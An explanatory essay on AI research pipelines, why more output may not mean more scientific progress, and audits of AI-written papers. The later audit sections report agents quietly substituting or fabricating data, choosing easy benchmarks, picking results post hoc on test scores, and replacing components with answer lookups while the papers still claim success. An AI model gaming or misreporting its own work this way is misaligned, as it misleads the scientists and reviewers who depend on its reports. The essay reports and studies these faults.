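# Research Output from Automated Agents and Genuine Scientific Progress

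## What automated research systems produce, and what counts as progress

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do scientific work with little human supervision. The systems read earlier papers, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, and write up the results. They are built on large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code in response to text. Since 2024 they have been able to go from an idea to a finished paper within hours, for between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars. Knowledge may not grow as fast as the number of results, because a person or a system still has to find out which results are right and worth building on.

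A language model by itself only responds to prompts. To do research, it needs a loop in which it writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step based on that output. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, use the word "scaffold" for the code, prompts and tools that let a model act on its own in this way. A research agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out research tasks with little supervision. An AI-scientist pipeline is a system of research agents that goes from idea to experiment to finished paper.

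Papers, whether written by people or automated systems, reach readers by two main routes. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who advise on whether to publish it. Authors can also post manuscripts on a preprint server, a website such as arXiv, without waiting for peer review. In machine learning, the most prestigious outlets are conferences, and their workshops accept papers much more readily.

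### How the AI Scientist makes a paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners built one of the best-documented automated research pipelines. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced it, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described a later version. The pipeline does machine learning research, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

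A person first names a subfield or broad theme, and the model proposes research directions, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan. In one version, the model also scores its ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and keeps an archive of them from which it generates variations. The pipeline then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work.

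The experiment stage has two versions. In the template-based version, people supply a working program that trains a small model, and the agent edits it. The agent runs up to five experiments, each with a two-hour limit, and gets up to four attempts to repair code that crashes. The template-free version writes its own program and explores a branching tree of variants. If a script crashes, or if a model that reads images flags the plots as unclear, the pipeline marks that branch as buggy and may try to fix it. Otherwise it refines the branch. The search starts with a bare prototype, then moves to tuning, the main experiments, and finally ablations, in which the agent removes or varies one component at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant to carry forward. The pipeline repeats runs with different random seeds to calculate averages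 and error bars.

The agent then fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and searches the literature again for works to cite. Finally, the pipeline reviews its own paper using an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers or recommends acceptance. The reviewer writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and combines them into one decision. The template-free version used OpenAI's o3 for ideas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reviewing. These models date from 2024 or 2025 and are no longer at the frontier.

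The 2024 system cost about $15 per paper. In an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), seven manuscripts cost $42 in total, or $6 each, but each also took about 3.5 hours of human work, and five of the twelve ideas failed at the experiment stage. The template-free version takes from several hours to more than 15. Jeff Clune, one of its designers, estimated its cost at around $140 per paper in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. These figures are averages over all papers, good or bad. The team submitted three manuscripts to a workshop, where one scored above the acceptance bar, but people had picked the most promising outputs at every stage before that. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that counting the discarded papers raises the total cost.

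Later pipelines differ widely in price, depending on how much searching and experimenting they do before writing. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that ran psychology-style studies with human participants in about 17 hours each, not counting data collection. In *MatHarness* (2026), a materials science pipeline, the language models cost at most a few tens of dollars, while the simulations took about 970 hours on graphics processors. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports a cost of about $3,800 per task. Its system attempted 107 research problems from leading machine learning conferences and improved on the best human result in 80.4% of them.

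### Four ways to count

When people talk about how much science such a system does, they may mean any of these:

- Number of outputs: how many papers, proofs or analyses it finishes.
- Acceptance by reviewers: how many of those a journal, a conference or an automated reviewer would take.
- Correctness on checking: how many hold up when someone reruns the code, repeats the experiment or works through the proof.
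- Use by later work: how many other researchers actually build on.

Genuine progress means results that are correct, new and useful to later work. An agent's yield is the share of its outputs that prove to be all three after checking. Counting outputs takes almost no time, but a review takes hours, a proper check can take days or months, and it may be years before anyone knows whether a result was useful. Early figures are therefore mostly counts of outputs.

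Suppose a pipeline is used to improve the training of small image classifiers. It tests a method that weakens one of the training penalties as training goes on. On a standard dataset, the new method gets 92.0% of the test images right, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary method. The pipeline writes an eight-page paper with forty references. Three workshop reviewers like the idea, find the writing clear and give scores of 6, 6 and 7, which is enough for acceptance. A year later, a student opens the code and sees that the new method trained for thirty passes through the data and the ordinary one for only twenty, because the pipeline never changed a default setting. With thirty passes each, the gap disappears. Nobody ever uses the method, but the paper still counts as one output and one acceptance.

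The reviewers in this story judged the manuscript, but the mistake was in the code, so they were not careless to miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that peer review does not normally cover code, even in computational research, where most of the science is in the code and data.

Published claims about pipelines often substitute one of these measures for another. For example, Lu and colleagues report that the quality of the AI Scientist's papers rises steadily with newer models, but they measure quality by their automated reviewer's score. That score is evidence about acceptance, and it may well track correctness too, but someone has to test whether it does.

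### The production-progress paradox

The worry that publishing more papers may not bring more progress is older than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox. By their figures, the rate of publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on every measure they could find. They use "progress" to mean a better understanding of the world. Before plate tectonics, geologists explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and they could have published any number of further papers in that tradition without learning that continents move.

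They rely on five pieces of evidence:

- Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature in 2023 that "disruptive" papers and patents, those that displace earlier work, make up an ever smaller share of the total.
- Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, as a rough gauge of how many ideas a field covers, and found that growth stopped in the early 2000s.
- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the early ones about as highly as the later ones, although funding and staff had grown enormously.
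- Matt Clancy found that in 1970 about 90% of the discoveries behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, and in 2015 about 50%. (This could also mean that recognition now takes longer.)
- Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results such as computer chip density, crop yields and life expectancy. Far more researchers were producing the same or slower growth.

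Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the volume of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as more are published, they fall back on work that is already famous, and unusual ideas are less likely to find readers. Universities also reward what they can count, which pushes researchers towards safe, publishable projects. On this view, using AI to write papers faster would not speed up scientific progress, because the rate of writing papers is not what limits it.

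The best-known item on their list is also the most disputed. Park's team used the CD index, which is based on the later works that cite a given paper, its references, or both. If F of them cite the paper and none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only the references, the score is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score suggests that the paper made its predecessors irrelevant. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2 scores 0.4. But if the database has lost the paper's list of references, B and R both drop to zero, and the paper, regardless of its content, gets a perfect 1 from a single citation.

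*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that this had happened on a large scale. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the original data held around 970,000 papers with a perfect score, most of them with no recorded references. The critics looked up a random sample and found that 93% of the papers did have references. Because such gaps are more common in older records, they make the past look more disruptive than it was. Nature published the critique in August 2026. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from the Brussels university VUB that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

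The original team disagrees. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, applied the critics' own dataset, metric and exclusion rules and still found a statistically significant decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It also says that a fifth of the critics' sample consists of editorials, obituaries, book reviews and similar items, which by their nature cite nothing. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises a separate objection, that the growing volume of citations distorts the index. Curry and Waltman (2026), two specialists in the study of research, declined to take a side in *Disruption eruption*, and in October Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, still described the dispute as not fully resolved.

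For now, the CD index is weak evidence either way. The episode still illustrates the four measures well. The 2023 paper passed review at Nature and has more than 1,000 citations, but three years later experts still disagree about whether its main result is correct.

Bloom's economic evidence does not depend on citations, but it has critics too. An OECD review cites the argument that chips have kept improving in ways that transistor density does not capture, though the review finds that other evidence broadly supports the slowdown in agriculture. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that US productivity is growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s even though research has expanded. This evidence supports the fairly modest claim that progress per researcher has fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the trend in total progress is less clear.

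Whether AI agents would help depends on the reason for the fall. Ritter writes that many economists think discoveries have become harder to make as knowledge accumulates. If so, science needs more cheap research labour, and agents would help even if little of their work led to discoveries. If the problem is too many papers, agents would make it worse by producing more of them cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that discoveries may get harder within a field, but they argue that new fields keep opening up with easy problems to solve.

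A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay concerns systems much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders it responds to were predicting what very different future systems would do. Smith (2026) is optimistic in *A golden age of science is coming*, arguing that AI can do things that human researchers cannot, even in groups. If that is right, what happened when more human researchers were hired is a poor guide to how AI will affect science.

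Narayanan has since narrowed the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan views AI as a "normal" technology unless and until there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In a later comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan wrote that it is probably too early to tell whether the paradox will catch up with companies that rely on AI-led research. The comment sets aside the limits that Narayanan's own group had found in agents' creativity and judgement, since those might soon go away. The more basic problem, Narayanan argued, is that people optimise for the wrong thing because gains in productivity are obvious at once, while progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

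### Two hypotheses

One possibility is that insight grows in proportion to output, so ten times as many results contain about ten times as many good ones, and science benefits. The other is that checking results and choosing among them replaces producing them as the slow step.

Research output can grow without the field finding more good results. If 5% of results are correct, new and useful, raising output from 1,000 to 10,000 results a year raises the number of good ones from 50 to 500. But if checkers can assess only 1,000 a year and can't tell beforehand which are promising, they still find 50, and the other 450 go unchecked. To find more, the field needs more review capacity (the number of results that competent checkers, human or machine, can assess in a given time) or a reliable way to decide what to check.

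There is early evidence for both. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a pipeline that analyses a dataset in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. The scientists who worked with it reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, up to 20 cycles. They judged value for themselves, within single runs that one group could still read. By contrast, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The respondents reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. A growing backlog is compatible with faster progress, but it suggests that these researchers are no longer short of ideas.

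Experiments, as well as reading, can be the slow step. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, an AI drug discovery company that, to shorten its timelines, built its own animal research facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. A pipeline can write the next hypothesis in minutes, but that does not shorten the animal experiments themselves.

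## Theoretical models of why output can outgrow knowledge

In the 1960s, computer engineers asked how much faster a machine would run with many processors instead of one. The two standard answers, Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law, also apply to a laboratory where agents speed up some of the work and people do the rest at the old pace.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping, which a machine apparently had to carry out one step after another. Even if engineers cut that share by half or slightly more, extra processors could make the whole program only five to seven times faster. Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the argument is now usually written as

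speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

where s is the share of the time that goes on sequential steps, p is the remaining share, and N is the number of processors that split it. Suppose that checking takes up 20% of a research project and agents do everything else ten times faster. The project then runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times, faster. With infinitely fast agents it would run five times faster.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a bigger computer to run the same problem in less time. They keep the running time about the same and choose a finer grid or more time steps. If s and p are the shares of time on the larger machine, the formula becomes

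scaled speedup = s + pN

If a laboratory still spends 20% of its time on checking and agents do the rest ten times as fast, it gets through 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. For the same programs at a fixed size, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

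Gustafson's law assumes that the sequential part stays the same size as the problem grows. That was roughly true of loading a program, but ten times as many research results need about ten times as much checking, unless one check can cover many results. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month, adds that doing more work is not the same as solving a bigger problem. If the work grows with the cube of a grid's resolution, a thousand times as much computing makes the grid only ten times finer.

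### The rebound effect

Economists call Gustafson's observation the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. In 1865 Jevons noticed that more efficient engines had increased coal consumption, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists improved efficiency and elastic demand as the conditions for a direct rebound. Demand is elastic when people want much more of something as it gets cheaper. Demand for experiments is probably elastic, because many researchers report a backlog of untested ideas.

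*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. For most kinds of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing a lot more. These are employees' own estimates, but they fit the rebound pattern.

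Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, find that researchers mostly have no incentive to spend the time these tools save on more careful work, even if the tools are free and make no mistakes. Their model comes from foraging theory, the branch of ecology that studies how animals divide their time between sources of food. In it, a researcher spends a fixed time finding out what a project is worth, then drops it or develops it. Development includes required work, such as figures and formatting, and optional work, such as follow-up experiments. The researcher should stop developing a project when v × u′(t) = λ, where v is the project's full value, u′(t) is the rate at which further work captures that value, and λ is the researcher's average gain per unit of time across projects.

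Faster discovery or faster formatting raises λ, so the researcher stops work on each paper sooner. If one more month of follow-up experiments would add a tenth to a paper's value, that month is worthwhile when a new paper takes a year, but not when it takes three months. However, Duede and colleagues find that a tool that speeds up the optional work itself makes papers more thorough.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a workload model by Grafström in which AI shortens some tasks, expands those that need judgement, and creates new ones. As a result, researchers probably end up working more, though they may work less where there is less pressure to publish.

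### Filters and shared blind spots

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 10% are good. Reviewers have time to check 50. They accept 80% of the good results they see and 20% of the bad ones. If they pick at random, they see about 5 good results and 45 bad ones, and accept about 4 good and 9 bad. If agents produced 10,000 results of the same quality, reviewers would still check 50 and accept about the same number of good and bad ones.

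Suppose a filter screens results before they reach the reviewers, passing 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones. Of the original 1,000 results, 90 good and 90 bad get through. The 50 checks cover 25 of each, and the reviewers accept 20 good and 5 bad. They find five times as many good results as without the filter, with the same amount of reviewing.

This assumes that a bad result that fooled the filter is no more likely than other bad results to fool the reviewers. But if the filter and the reviewers both check only the paper, both will miss a mistake in the code. When several agents or reviewers share mistakes, known as correlated errors, their agreement adds little evidence. In the worst case, the reviewers accept every bad result that the filter lets through.

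| How the reviewers choose 50 results | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Filter, independent errors | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Filter, reviewers accept 60% of the bad results it passes | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Filter, reviewers accept all the bad results it passes | 20 | 25 | 44% |

The reviewers are no worse at their job in the last row. They would still accept only 20% of all 900 bad results, but the bad results that pass the filter are exactly the ones they can't catch. They find 20 good results instead of 4, but they can't tell which 20 of the 45 are good.

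Shared errors can also mislead a whole field. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) considers a yes-or-no question on which many papers take a side. A share s of the papers come from the same AI and repeat its answer. The rest are independent, and each is right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, the majority of papers is still right only if s is below 1 − 1/(2q). If independent papers are right 80% of the time, that limit is 37.5%, and above it reading more papers doesn't help. If the AI also reviews the papers and accepts only half of those that disagree with it, the limit drops to about 17%. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that comparison, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

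### Rewards for what is easy to measure

In these examples nobody was trying to get a weak result accepted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on two older accounts of why people might try. One is by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. A university that rewards the number of papers may therefore get more papers and less checking of results.

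Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that output can outgrow knowledge without anyone cheating or even thinking about it. In their simulation, laboratories that publish more are more likely to have successors that inherit their methods, so methods that yield many publications spread even if they also yield more false findings. A coding error stopped a laboratory's own rate of replicating earlier work from affecting its success, but Smaldino and McElreath reported in a 2023 correction that their conclusions did not change. A separate team rebuilt the model for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, at first without Smaldino and McElreath's knowledge.

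### Verification pressure

Several models from 2026 ask what happens to these incentives when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, define verification pressure as the number of claims times the cost of a decisive check, divided by the community's capacity for checking. If the pressure is above 1, each claim gets a proper check with probability q = 1/pressure. Otherwise reviewers rely on a proxy, such as a benchmark score or the look of technical depth. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

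1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance of the papers' true value. Take r = 1. A conference that can check half its claims gets a correlation of 0.89. If claims grow tenfold and capacity stays the same, it can check one in twenty, and the correlation drops to 0.73. It never goes below 0.71, because the proxy carries some information of its own.

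In this model, a flood of claims does only limited damage unless authors respond to it. You et al. also let authors divide their effort between sound research and looking good on the proxy. If (1 − q) times the payoff from looking good is at least as large as the payoff from the first bit of sound research, authors do no sound research. You et al. present this collapse as the default outcome if AI keeps inflating claims while checking capacity stays fixed. The formula supports only the weaker claim that, even with no checks, authors give up sound research only if the payoff from looking good is at least as large as the payoff from that first bit. AI writing tools might create that condition, but the model doesn't show whether they will.

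*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models checking that is split between software and people. In the model, the share of results that get checked is m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), capped at 1, where m is the share of checking that software can do at any scale, V is human capacity, κ is the human effort each result needs, and G is the number of results. If people can check 50 results and software can't check any, 5% of 1,000 results get checked, or 0.5% of 10,000. If software can do 60% of the checking, the share is 62% for 1,000 results and about 60% for 10,000.

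In Kuhle's model, readers can check only some papers and use the author's reputation to decide which. They ignore authors with a poor reputation, trust those with a good one, and check the ones in between. As writing takes less effort, the number of papers grows but readers' attention doesn't, so they ignore or trust more of the authors they would once have checked. When writing takes no effort, the share of papers that readers check falls to zero. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, readers then use papers only from authors who are right at least two thirds of the time. As a result, they miss correct results from unknown authors and accept mistakes from established ones.

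### A game between authors and reviewers

Liu and colleagues combine both sides in an evolutionary game, a model in which strategies that pay better become more common. Authors either write for acceptance, choosing projects and presentation that reviewers tend to reward, or do exploratory research, where recognition is less certain. Reviewers either check carefully or judge by a proxy. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies. Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that rely on a proxy. The payoff equations are:

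- Advantage of writing for acceptance over exploring: α + βy
- Advantage of proxy review over careful review: γ + κx

The term α combines the savings from writing for acceptance with how much it raises or lowers a paper's chances under careful review, and β measures how much those chances improve as proxy review spreads. The term γ reflects the balance between the time that proxy review saves and what reviewers gain from being accurate, and κ measures the extra workload when more authors write for acceptance. The share of authors who write for acceptance, x, and the share of reviewers who use proxy review, y, change according to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy) and dy/dt = r × y(1 − y)(γ + κx), where r is the speed at which reviewers adapt relative to authors.

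The game has two stable outcomes if α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ. Under these conditions, authors do better by exploring when every review is careful, and by writing for acceptance when none is. Reviewers do better by reviewing carefully when every author explores, and by using proxy review when none does. The community ends up either with exploration and careful review or with writing for acceptance and proxy review. In the second case, a single author who switches to exploring does worse, and so does a single reviewer who switches to careful review.

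The numbers that follow are illustrative. Liu and colleagues chose them to show how the model behaves, and did not estimate them from any real conference. With α = −0.1, β = 0.4, γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, authors start to prefer writing for acceptance once more than 25% of reviews use a proxy. Reviewers start to prefer the proxy once more than 50% of authors write for acceptance. A falling curve through that point (x* = 0.5, y* = 0.25) separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. Its equation is

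G(y) − G(y*) = r × [F(x) − F(x*)]

with F(x) = γ ln x − (γ + κ) ln(1 − x) and G(y) = α ln y − (α + β) ln(1 − y). For r = 1 and 40% of authors writing for acceptance, the boundary is at about 34% proxy review. A community that starts with 30% recovers. One that starts with 40% ends up with only proxy reviews, even though most of its authors and reviewers were doing the right thing at the start.

In both outcomes, 65% of submissions are accepted, so counting papers shows no difference. If an accepted acceptance-seeking paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the value rises to 0.78. Whether there is harm therefore depends on the assumed value of the papers, which would have to be measured separately.

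In the variant closest to automated research, authors who write for acceptance submit two papers for every one that an exploratory author submits. Under careful review, each paper written for acceptance has a net payoff of 0.35, compared with 0.45 for an exploratory paper. Two such papers yield 0.70, so writing for acceptance has the higher payoff even if every reviewer is careful, and the good outcome is no longer stable.

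Liu and colleagues examine two remedies. One is auditing, in which an outside body pays for careful review of a fraction a of submissions. This changes the authors' advantage to α + β(1 − a)y. With the illustrative numbers, a community recovers from any mixed starting point if more than 75% of submissions are audited, though other numbers would give a different threshold. The audits also need reviewers from outside the overworked pool.

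The other remedy rewards reviewers for careful work. This works when the reward exceeds 0.2, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1 to an author. The reward can be temporary. With a reward of 0.3 and both bad practices at 80%, it has to last 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to any real period. By then the community has crossed the boundary and keeps recovering without the reward. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which uses a different model, also finds that rewarding people for checking AI output reduces harmful over-reliance on it, though not equally for everyone.

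*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the evidence for this cycle in 230 publications and institutional records. It found good evidence that AI has scaled up both writing and reviewing, that authors can manipulate automated reviewers, and that conferences have responded with new rules. It found much less evidence on how authors adapt to those rules or on long-term effects, and single studies rarely follow the whole sequence.

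### The case for many attempts

Making many attempts and keeping the best few is a sound way to search when each attempt takes few resources. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how an unreleased version of Claude worked in August 2026 on the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents, and raised the share of these zeros known to lie where the hypothesis puts them from about 42% to more than 66%. Mathematicians read and condensed one argument instead of having to review 600 papers, and a computer checked the formal proof.

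The filtering example also becomes more favourable if the filter can change. With more results, the filter can be stricter, because enough good ones remain even if most are lost. Suppose a filter passes 10% of good results and 0.1% of bad ones. From 1,000 results it leaves about 11, too few to fill 50 reviews. From 10,000 it leaves about 100 good and 9 bad, and the reviewers accept about 37 good and 1 bad. With the looser filter they accepted 20 good and 5 bad, so producing ten times as many results now helps.

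Making a filter stricter doesn't always make it more accurate. If it ranks results by a noisy proxy metric (a measurable score that stands in for what the researcher wants), the top results may just be the luckiest attempts. You et al. calculate how the best score grows with the number of attempts when large gains are rare but possible. For one such distribution (Pareto with exponent 3), a hundred times as many attempts make the typical best score 4.6 times as high, even if no attempt is really better than another. Rerunning the top-scoring attempt would reveal this, and agents make reruns easy.

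Replication could therefore do much of the filtering. In the example without a filter, the reviewers accepted 4 good and 9 bad results, so 31% were good. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would raise that share to 64%, and a third would raise it to 88%. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, describe replication as a ratchet that gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones. They also warn that whatever makes the first findings unreliable affects the replications too. The 88% figure assumes independent checks, so three runs of an agent with the same blind spot would not reach it.

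You and colleagues want AI to do this kind of work instead of imitating human reviews. It could repeat experiments with different random seeds, look for leaked data and check whether the baseline was set up properly, which would catch the unequal training runs in the image-classifier story. Kuhle's model also produces the opposite result if the cost of checking falls faster than the cost of writing. In one scenario, where it falls twice as fast, readers eventually check every paper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes that evaluation may also have a rebound effect, so that a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions checks them all. It adds that routine evaluation might become plentiful while evaluation that needs context or carries high stakes stays scarce.

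Human reviewers could also use their hours better. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated a large machine learning conference, using data from two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. With three full reviews per paper, which take six expert hours, the simulated conference accepts 74% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%. With eight, which take 16 hours, it accepts 90%. In the proposed alternative, an AI check turns away a fifth of the submissions, other submitters rank short summaries of the rest, and only 30% of all submissions get full reviews. This takes 3.4 hours per submission and accepts 95.5% of the same group. The simulation assumes how accurate the AI check and the summary rankings are, but the alternative still does better when those assumptions are fairly far off. The simulation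 also defines quality as whatever readers' judgements have in common, so a mistake that all readers make counts as quality.

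## AI-written papers checked by experts and against their code

The filtering examples above assumed, for illustration, that 10% of agents' results were good. To find the real share, someone has to read a system's papers, including the weak ones, and compare them with their code and data. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026. Some found almost nothing that a good conference would accept, while an automated reviewer scored a Google system's papers above the average accepted paper.

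### Peer review as a first test

In 2025, one of three manuscripts written by AI Scientist v2, the template-free version of the AI Scientist, passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The team withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do in advance. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. People had helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

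Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such acceptances are weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that pass. Reviewers with only a few hours may not find out whether a result is correct, and their decisions are partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS assigned some papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. A rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 15% chance of getting into a workshop, submitting three such papers gives a 39% chance of at least one acceptance.

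Agents4Science, a conference for research done mainly by AI, started in 2025 and used both human and AI reviewers. It accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* was written by a team whose paper the conference accepted as a borderline case, after it passed correctness checks and a code audit. Three of the team's four research ideas had failed. The fourth was to detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules) by measuring how much the chatbot's answers vary. It failed too, and the AI system worked out that this was because well-aligned models refuse in nearly identical words, which the method treats as a sign that nothing is wrong. The paper reported this negative result. The team also saw the models ignore statistical validity, for example by running an experiment with only one random seed.

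Audits can also be wrong. For another submission, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* usefully noted that the code contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside website. But it also listed as a red flag that the code called gpt-5 and o3, which it said did not exist in OpenAI's public interface, although OpenAI offered both.

### Faults that do not show in the paper

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested two open-source pipelines, AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four faults that a reader of the finished paper would probably miss. Shah presented the findings at a research integrity conference on 6 May 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026), but the tests used older models. The team had AI Scientist v2 write its code with OpenAI's o3-mini because its usual model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available.

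The team invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The systems had to find a way to sort sequences of coloured shapes into two classes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". The four faults were:

- Benchmark selection: testing a method on the datasets that make it look good. The team offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked for four. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best known score for each dataset, and 18% of the time when it could not.
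- Data leakage: letting information from the test data into training. The team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method could not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The papers did not always mention the substitution.
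- Metric misuse: reporting only the measure that looks best. The team supplied two equally valid measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first, which is arbitrary but not self-serving.
- Post hoc selection: trying many versions and reporting whichever does best on the test data. The team gave each system five finished candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the worst candidate in training now looked best on the test. AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, compared with never before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

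The team then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these faults in a set of projects, half of them faulty. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The logs help because in post hoc selection, for example, the paper describes only the winning run, and the other runs appear only in the log. Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The team planted some of the faults by hand because the systems rarely or never committed them, so the detection rates for natural mistakes may differ.

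NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* includes replies from a designer of each system. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings deserve to be taken seriously. Jeff Clune said the AI Scientist team does not advocate publishing its output as is. The experiments support the claim that a selection step that can see test scores produces misleading papers, whether or not anything in the system aims to mislead. This is a weaker claim than the article's headline, which suggests that agents might not be honest.

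*Beyond Execution*, an August 2026 audit by Yu and colleagues, found similar shortcuts in agents' code that ran without errors but no longer tested what the paper claimed. The agents had shrunk datasets, cut training short, or replaced a component that failed with a lookup table or a function that already had the answers.

Agents may also write up nonsense because someone asks them to. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agent systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as claims about perpetual motion, and told them to write a full research report supporting each one. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the other six systems ran on GPT-5.4. They almost never refused, and their average time per report ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes. No system scored above 27.4% for "resistance", but this score makes the systems look somewhat worse than they were. Resistance is 100 minus the average of three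 scores, one of which is the quality of the report, so a perfectly written report that debunked the claim would get only 67%. A more direct measure is how well the reports preserved the original claim, on which the systems scored between 67 and 95 out of 100. These results show how agents respond to a bad request, but not how often they reach false conclusions unprompted.

### Judging all the papers a system writes

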